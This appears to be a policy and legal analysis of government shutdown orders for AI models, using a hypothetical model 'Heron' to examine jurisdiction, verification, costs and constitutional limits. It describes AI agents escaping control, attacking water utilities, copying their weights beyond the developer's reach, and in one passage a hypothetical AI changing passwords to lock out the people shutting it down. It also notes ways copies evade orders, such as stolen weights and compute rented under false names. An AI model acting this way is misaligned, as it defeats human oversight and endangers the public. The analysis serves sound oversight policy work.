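A shutdown order can most easily reach the copies of Heron on Marlow's servers in Virginia, because Marlow is an American company and controls the machines. Anyone with an account can check whether customers still have access by sending Heron a question, as Willison did with Fable 5 in June. But an outsider gets the same error message whether Marlow has stopped Heron completely or still lets its researchers use it.

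Internal use is therefore much harder to verify, and the order has to cover it explicitly. Even with the inspections the AI Kill Switch Act provides for, officials would need records of which programs ran on which chips, and would have to check that Marlow was not running Heron under another name. Electricity use would prove little, since the same chips might be running a different model.

The government could also order Marlow to switch off its servers in Ireland, because the order binds the company wherever its machines are. The CLOUD Act of 2018 similarly requires American providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. But an American inspector has no right to enter a building in Dublin. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would allow investigations abroad only "consistent with applicable law", so officials would probably need Irish help.

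### Copies at cloud companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. Each developer's models run in a separate account in each region. AWS says in its documentation that its own staff operate these accounts and that the developers have no access to them.

Anthropic therefore could not switch off Fable 5 on Bedrock by itself. In June it asked AWS to revoke access to both restricted models for all Bedrock users, according to the website The State of AI. AWS agreed, so what would have happened if it had refused remains untested.

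A safer order would name the cloud company as well as Marlow. Under the House bill, a cloud company that ran Heron and sold access to it could itself be a covered entity, but only if it met the bill's revenue condition. Otherwise the government would have to rely on Marlow's contract with the cloud company. Verifying a shutdown is fairly simple if every cloud company is organised like Bedrock, because an inspector would have a short list of accounts to check.

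### Government installations

A shutdown order to the developer may have no effect on a copy on a military network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplies its Claude models to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Once a model is installed, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also cannot see users' requests or the risk scores that software on the military version assigns to them.

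The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of being able to disable Claude in the middle of an operation. In its defense, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for these copies, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. A military customer wants to know that its supplier cannot turn a model off, but a shutdown order to the supplier would depend on the supplier being able to do so.

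The president or the defense secretary would have to order the Pentagon to stop its own copy. In March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but it could presumably act faster if a model malfunctioned dangerously. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's February order. Only people with security clearances could check compliance on classified systems.

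Some government users depend on a developer's service, as other customers do. Parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 after the June export order, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

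### Copies that nobody at Marlow controls

The hospital runs its licensed copy of Heron on its own machines. Marlow might be able to disable that copy if the licence software checks in with Marlow's servers. Otherwise the government would have to order the hospital to stop using it, which the House bill would not allow because the hospital does not offer Heron to anyone else. Marlow would have to notify its users, but the notice would not oblige the hospital to do anything. If a hundred customers had private copies, officials might need a hundred inspections, and Canadian authorities would have to deal with any customers in Canada.

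Nobody can receive an order on behalf of everyone who has downloaded Heron Mini, but officials could order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running it. That could help for a while, because the largest open models need more chips than most people own. But Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

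A government has more control before a model's weights are published. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Z.ai had at first given only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. An order issued before Z.ai published the weights could have kept them private, but it would have had to come from the Chinese government.

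Stolen weights are even harder to reach, because the government may not know who has them. If the thief rents computers from an American cloud company, an order to that company could stop the copy, but no American order will stop a copy that a foreign intelligence service runs in its own country.

| Copy of Heron | Who must receive the order | Within US jurisdiction? | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
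| Marlow's servers in Virginia | Marlow | Yes | Test requests for customer access; inspection for the rest |
| Marlow's internal research | Marlow | Yes | Inspection of computing records |
| Marlow's servers in Ireland | Marlow | The company is; the building is not | Remote records; inspection with Irish help |
| Cloud company's service | Cloud company and Marlow | Yes, if the company is American | Test requests and account records |
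| Pentagon installation | Defense Department | Yes, through the president | Cleared officials only |
| Hospital's private copy | Hospital, or Marlow if it can disable the copy | Only if the hospital is in the US | A visit to each site |
| Published weights | Websites and cloud companies; no one for private copies | Partly | Not possible for all copies |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or the thief's cloud company | Often not | Not possible without finding the copy |

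### Cutting off the computing power

Instead of relying on Marlow, the government could order the companies that own the computers to cut it off. But those companies know less about what their customers are doing than they would need to know to comply.

Cloud providers know most when they run the model themselves. AWS automatically checks Bedrock for abuse and can suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Its staff review customers' content only for models whose developers require human review, and AWS does not share that content with the developers.

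A customer can also rent bare machines and install its own software. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and how much data goes in and out. It might recognise a large AI workload from this, but would struggle to tell Heron from another model of similar size. The order would have to name a customer or particular machines, so agents that had rented computers under false names could escape it. SB 1047's identity checks for large customers would have helped to catch such agents, but not those using small amounts of computing power in many places.

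Orders of this kind also stop systems other than the targeted model. If a cloud company suspended Marlow's whole account, both the new version of Heron and last year's would go down, so an ambulance service could not use the older one as a fallback.

Disconnecting the affected machines from the network is often a better first step than shutting them down. It would stop Heron's agents from reaching the water utilities in Ohio and let investigators examine the machines while they were still running. But the agents would keep running as well, so this works only if every connection is cut.

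### The cost of a sudden stop

Some customers will not know how much they depend on a model until they lose it. Three days after Trump's February ban on Anthropic's products, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the court. The agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Trade associations for government contractors described frozen partnerships and confusion over products made with the help of Anthropic's models.

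The June withdrawal took a good tool for fixing faulty code away from people who defend computer systems, while attackers could keep using other models. CEPA recounts that Anthropic showed the research behind the order to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the restrictions "harm US cybersecurity". In the disputed test, researchers had asked Fable 5 to fix faulty code, a task defenders do every day.

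Switching to an older version can reduce the damage. The State of AI reports that in June, new requests went to a weaker model automatically. A weaker model is good enough for a programmer who can check the result. It is riskier for a hospital that has tested its procedures only with the newest Heron, because last year's version might give different advice about the same patient. The hospital needs to test the older version beforehand and have a way to work without AI in case both versions share the fault.

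Private copies of open-weight models are hard to control, but this also protects their users from a mistaken shutdown order. Hugging Face used a copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody outside the company could have switched that copy off.

### Why keep the weights?

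Deleting Heron right after it attacked a water supply would not remove any stolen copies, and the people trying to defend against it would have no copy to study.

Investigators could use the weights to run Heron in isolation, look for the cause of the attack and test a repair. They could also compare Heron's behaviour with that of an unidentified agent on another network to see whether a copy had escaped. Deployed models do not change on their own, as the California court noted, so Heron would behave next month as it does today if it had the same instructions and tools. Investigators would need the telemetry to identify those instructions and tools. Keeping the weights also lets Marlow restore the service if the order turns out to be a mistake.

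Someone could steal the weights or put them back into use. An order could reduce this risk by requiring Marlow to keep one encrypted copy offline and destroy the rest. Deleting every copy makes more sense once the investigation is over, or if nobody can store the model securely.

### What happens in exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might handle a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's most senior national-security advisers. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, with 11 of those in a single group, and analysts filled the rest.

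The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The participants' plans depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from further aggression if it had attacked, but they wanted its help in locking down networks if the agents were acting alone, and they saw little chance of doing both. A shutdown order raises a similar problem because officials must know whom to send it to. When Hugging Face first reported the July 2026 attack, they would not have known which company that was.

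All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to unplug them safely. They would have needed help from many companies, some of them foreign. Participants in one group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to ask for that help. Participants thought it was worth isolating suspect data centres whoever was to blame. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a channel to China set up in advance.

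These results show what the participants thought they would need, but not whether a shutdown would have worked. The designers had decided that the agents would be everywhere by the second half, so an order to one developer could achieve little by then. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates emergencies in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". A shutdown order may help in the first kind. For the second, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer things to attack.

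Other exercises have followed. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND researchers and others have run exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 in each. The scenario in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* began earlier in a crisis, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at one AI laboratory. An order to a single company would be most useful at that stage, when officials would also be least sure they needed it.

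### Is partial reach worth having?

Critics can argue that shutting down Heron is pointless if anyone can download a model almost as good. How good the alternatives are depends on the measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across a broader range of abilities between January and May 2026.

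Some tests show a bigger gap and some show none. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on material from public tests, so the private results are probably more reliable. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws, which is closer to carrying out an attack.

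A model six months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox patches into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the patches. Axios reports that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A US shutdown order to a leading developer would not have prevented either case.

Withdrawing a closed model therefore mostly delays misuse. AISI points out that defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in the months before open models catch up. The June order was badly suited to this because it took Fable 5 away from defenders as well as attackers. Officials would gain more by blocking suspected attackers and leaving access open to hospitals, utilities and security teams.

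The objection is much weaker when the danger is loss of control. If Heron's agents are attacking Ohio from Marlow's servers, switching off those servers stops them, even if people can download many other models. Lieu's August warning about hacks concerned closed-weight models, which run mainly on computers belonging to their developers and a few cloud companies, so a handful of orders could reach them. Switching off Marlow's servers would still stop Heron's agents if open models became just as capable, but not once the agents had copied Heron's weights to a computer that Marlow did not control.

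## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and under what safeguards?

Supporters and critics of a shutdown power mostly disagree about who should decide, how much evidence an order should require, and how soon someone independent should review it. The US Constitution probably lets an official stop a dangerous model before holding a hearing, if the hearing follows within days. An order with no end date is harder to defend, and an order that punishes a developer for its opinions is unlawful however short it is. The best compromise is probably to let an official act immediately on credible evidence, using the narrowest measure that would work, and to have the order lapse within days unless a judge extends it.

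### The case for a power in statute

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the June order shows why Congress should act. He writes that officials had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument", without defined risk thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He wants officials to restrict a model first and shut it down only if restrictions are not enough. His Republican co-sponsor, Moran, calls this stewardship, meaning that people should keep the ability to control the technology they build.

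The U.S. House bill is looser than Lieu's description of it. It requires a proportionate response but does not require the Secretary to try, or even consider, a milder measure before ordering a shutdown. A judge might read that duty into the word "proportionate", but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

Lieu also compares his bill to recalls of food, toys and cars, but recall laws vary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to hold a hearing before it orders a recall, and has to go to court over an imminent hazard. Food law is a closer match for an AI emergency. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall before anyone falls ill if there is a reasonable probability that a product will cause serious illness or death. It must first give the company a chance to act voluntarily, and it must offer a hearing within two days of the order, which is sooner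 than under Lieu's bill.

The campaign group ControlAI, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, supports the bill as a first step. Its US executive director, Connor Leahy, said in an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that the government must be able to shut down AI systems "when they threaten national security". ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the switch as mainly a set of procedures for quickly stopping the development and use of an advanced system. The group also worked with Alex Sobel on his proposal to the British Parliament, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

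Sobel's amendment had a much narrower trigger than Leahy's phrase, requiring a compromised network and a catastrophic risk. "National security" alone would do little to restrain an official. The Pentagon invoked national security against Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the June order, compares AI models to aircraft, which regulators test before they fly and can ground afterwards. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei also calls for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but does not specify them.

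The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn suggests one such measure, which is to make the government persuade a judge. It would also raise the standard from an unacceptable risk to an imminent catastrophic one. If Heron could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the risk might be unacceptable for months before any attack was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Whether it would depends on how much power the government has now, which no court has settled.

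### Error, politics and sabotage

Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". In June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was political, but without a written standard, nobody could check whether the Commerce Department had treated Anthropic as it would treat a company it liked.

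In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. With such standards, an official ordering a shutdown could point to the rule a developer had broken. Standards would help less with a danger nobody had foreseen, so an emergency power would still need its own trigger.

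R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that the Commerce Department acted without published criteria or notice, based on a third party's claim. It warns that any future administration could now use the same tool against any company that became "inconvenient". A statute would reduce this danger only if it specified precisely when the government could act. Lieu's bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official looking for an excuse to act against Marlow could probably find one, although the order would still have to be proportionate.

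Frazier and Klaassen call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The answers affect one another. A low standard of evidence that does limited harm when officials can only suspend one account for a weekend would be reckless if they could close a model that hospitals depend on.

Other critics think the switch itself would be a weakness. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service, but argues that both deliberately build a point of failure into systems the economy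 relies on.

The comparison is weaker than it looks for a model like Heron. Marlow can already turn Heron off, as Anthropic could with Fable 5. Under Lieu's bill, officials would send Marlow an order and Marlow's staff would carry it out, so the government would not hold a key that someone could steal. The objection is stronger if companies respond by building a single control that quickly stops service to every customer. A hacker who gained access to that control could cut off hospitals and utilities at the same time. Marlow could reduce this risk by requiring two employees to approve its use.

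The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. A switch that Marlow operated through those servers would then be useless, which is a good reason to put a second control somewhere the model cannot reach, such as the network connection, and to test it regularly. Both articles recommend better testing and security, which would make emergencies rarer but would not help officials end one.

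### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Marlow could argue that Heron is speech because it consists of code, or because it produces text. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights.

The leading case on code is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence. A federal judge sided with him in 1996, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The panel did not decide whether object code can be speech too. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein*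 is not binding precedent. Heron's weights resemble object code more than source code, because people don't read them to learn an engineer's ideas.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But Heron's users have their own rights to speak, for example by using it to draft a campaign leaflet, and to receive information. Harvard Law Review points out that the export rules' exception for widely available software reflects the same values.

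The government's reason for acting may matter more than whether the model is speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York wanted to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, because the state was responding to illegal conduct and would have done so whatever the shop sold. If officials shut Heron down because its agents were attacking water utilities, a court could reason the same way.

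*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also helps the government. The Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress was worried about a foreign adversary collecting data, not about what users said. However, Congress wrote that rule itself and gave the company months to comply, so judges might defer less to a cabinet secretary's overnight letter.

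The government's position is much weaker if it objects to what Heron writes. An order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers and lost. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Working instructions for making a nerve agent might meet that test, but political opinions would not.

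Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system with proper procedures. The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to bear the burden of proof, could hold up a film only briefly, and had to get a prompt decision from a judge. The Court has also insisted on standards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), it struck down rules that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks almost at will, since nobody could tell whether the mayor was favouring friendly papers. Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order could therefore also serve as a constitutional argument.

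A ten-day order based on logs of Heron's attack would probably be upheld. An indefinite order based on a prediction of what users might ask would be vulnerable to legal challenge if no judge had reviewed it. Even a one-day order would be unlawful if its purpose was retaliation. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon on that basis in its dispute with Anthropic.

### What hearing does the company get?

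The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing. Courts decide how much process is necessary using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the harm delay could cause.

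In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the Supreme Court held in the 1908 case about rotten food. A closer precedent for AI is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), which upheld federal inspectors' power to immediately close a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The Court upheld it partly because the law set specific standards and offered a quick review. A mine owner who asked for temporary relief would get an answer within five days, and the closure would lapse after 30 days unless a public hearing had been held.

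Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and guarantees no hearing, so Marlow could be shut down for weeks without any official having to hear its case. Prompt review by the appeals court might save the bill, but adding an expiry date and a guaranteed hearing would make it much safer.

Even a short shutdown order can be unlawful if the hearing comes too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found that the law did not guarantee one soon enough afterward. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified. A two-week shutdown of Heron would raise the same problem if the hearing came in the third week.

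Courts can give the government more time for a hearing and decision when independent evidence supports its action. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank officer, in part because a grand jury had already found reason to charge him with a crime. By analogy, a judge might accept a slower hearing for Marlow if an outside laboratory had confirmed the danger.

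Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification. Many of them would have to move, but the Court considered the effect on them indirect. A court would probably treat a company like Legion LegalTech the same way, so Congress would have to give customers a right to be heard.

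Mark and Scher think due process would be a minor obstacle if developers needed approval before release. A company still waiting for permission has less to lose than one with millions of customers. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer becomes entitled to develop its model.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

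Marlow would probably get no compensation for a short shutdown. The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month halt to building around a lake was not automatically a taking. The government also has a long-standing defence when it stops a harmful activity. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a state ban on alcohol made a brewery almost worthless, and the Court held that the state owed the brewer nothing.

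An indefinite order would give Marlow a better case, especially if the evidence of danger turned out to be wrong, because Marlow could show that it had lost the use of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. But the Court suggested in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of property other than land should expect that new regulation may sometimes make it worthless. Marlow would have its best case if the government seized Heron's weights for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when officials demanded part of a farmer's raisin crop.

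A company's claim for compensation normally would not stop a shutdown order, because the remedy is money. Congress could promise to compensate companies for mistaken orders even where the Constitution does not require it. That would make officials more careful, but some might wait too long for fear of being blamed for a bill of several hundred million dollars.

### The design choices

The most detailed proposal comes from Martijn Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he argues that Congress should create an independent agency to review advanced models, normally in the 30 days before release. If a serious threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written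 decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout.

Critics fear that AI companies would capture such an agency or that a president would control it. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because results depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". That fairly describes how Amazon's report reached the White House. His safeguards include fixed terms for the agency's leaders and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. But fixed terms may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that the president must be free to dismiss the sole director of a powerful agency. A federal judge is a stronger check because no president can dismiss one.

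Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown prevents some bad orders, and a judge can act overnight if necessary. But that is too slow when the damage will happen within the hour. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. A shutdown law could work the same way, and the order would end if the judge refused.

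Licensing moves the decision earlier. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The developer then bears the cost of delay, and no customer loses a service. But a licence cannot deal with a fault that appears after release, so it does not replace an emergency shutdown power.

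A shutdown order should have a fixed end date, so that officials have to look at the evidence again and customers of a wrongly accused company do not have to wait for a politician to admit a mistake. Because the danger may outlast the order, officials should be able to renew it, but only with new evidence or a finding that the original problem remains. Otherwise renewal could become a formality.

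**Trigger.** If the law allows a shutdown only after harm has occurred, officials will rarely shut down a harmless model, but they will sometimes act too late. If credible risk is enough, they will act too late less often but shut down more harmless models. A hostile official could also abuse this standard more easily, since a risk is easier to allege than an injury. Limiting the trigger to the four dangers Amodei lists would help by excluding subjects such as political bias.

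Rasser would require a fix and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restrict access for more serious risks, and allow an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 belonged near the bottom of this scale. Officials should be able to skip steps, however. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and note that an escaped agent may require several broad measures at once.

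**Independent findings.** A technical finding from outside the department's leadership might have prevented or narrowed the June order. Rasser suggests building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be testing one claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. It would not have those results for an experimental model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that attack would have ended before a 72-hour review did. A better rule would allow the order first and require the finding within 72 hours.

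Publishing the reasons for a shutdown order lets outsiders compare how officials treat different companies and gives a court something to review. But it could also help attackers exploit a flaw that Marlow has not yet fixed. Officials could publish a summary immediately, give the details to the judge and Marlow, and publish the rest once the flaw is fixed.

### Heron on a Friday evening

Suppose that at six on a Friday evening, a security firm warns the government that agents running on Heron seem to have broken into twenty water utilities. The agents appear ready to wreck the pumps at six on Monday morning. The traces point to Heron, but a criminal using another model could have left them. Officials estimate a 30% chance that the agents are running on Heron. If they are, and nobody stops them, the damage will be $2 billion.

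Some invented figures illustrate how the choices interact. A complete shutdown would prevent an attack by Heron but cost Marlow and its customers $40 million a day. Cutting Heron's agents off from the internet would cost $5 million a day and have a 90% chance of preventing the attack. Investigators need three days to establish the truth.

| Response | Cost if Heron is innocent | Expected cost if Heron is responsible | Expected cost at 30% |
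|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until harm has occurred | $0 | $2 billion | $600 million |
| Cut off Heron's agents for three days | $15 million | $215 million | $75 million |
| Shut Heron down for three days | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Shut Heron down for 18 days | $720 million | $720 million | $720 million |

Waiting for harm is the only response that would not burden Marlow if it is innocent, but on average it is far worse than a short restriction. Lieu's bill would also rule out an early order here, because an official who thinks the chance is 30% cannot honestly determine that an incident "has occurred".

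Going to a judge first would cause little delay here, because the government has the whole weekend to find one. The standard of proof matters more. If the government had to show that Heron was probably responsible, it would lose on Friday evening and the pumps might fail on Monday. It would probably win if it only had to show that there was credible evidence and that the restriction was modest. If the attack had been due at seven that Friday, even a sympathetic judge might have been too slow, and only an order reviewed afterwards would have worked.

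Officials should therefore need more evidence the more they want to stop. With these figures, cutting off the agents costs less on average than doing nothing if the chance that Heron is responsible is above about 1%. A complete shutdown costs less than cutting off the agents only if that chance is above about 53%. Officials could cut off the agents on Friday and seek a broader order if the evidence got stronger.

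When the possible disaster is large enough, this reasoning can make almost any suspicion seem to justify an order, and an official who dislikes Marlow can always claim that the chance is 30% instead of 1%. The law needs a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the feared damage rises, and someone outside the department has to check the estimate. The order also has to end on time, because a complete shutdown lasting 18 days, as the June restrictions did, would cost $720 million, more than the $600 million expected loss from doing nothing.
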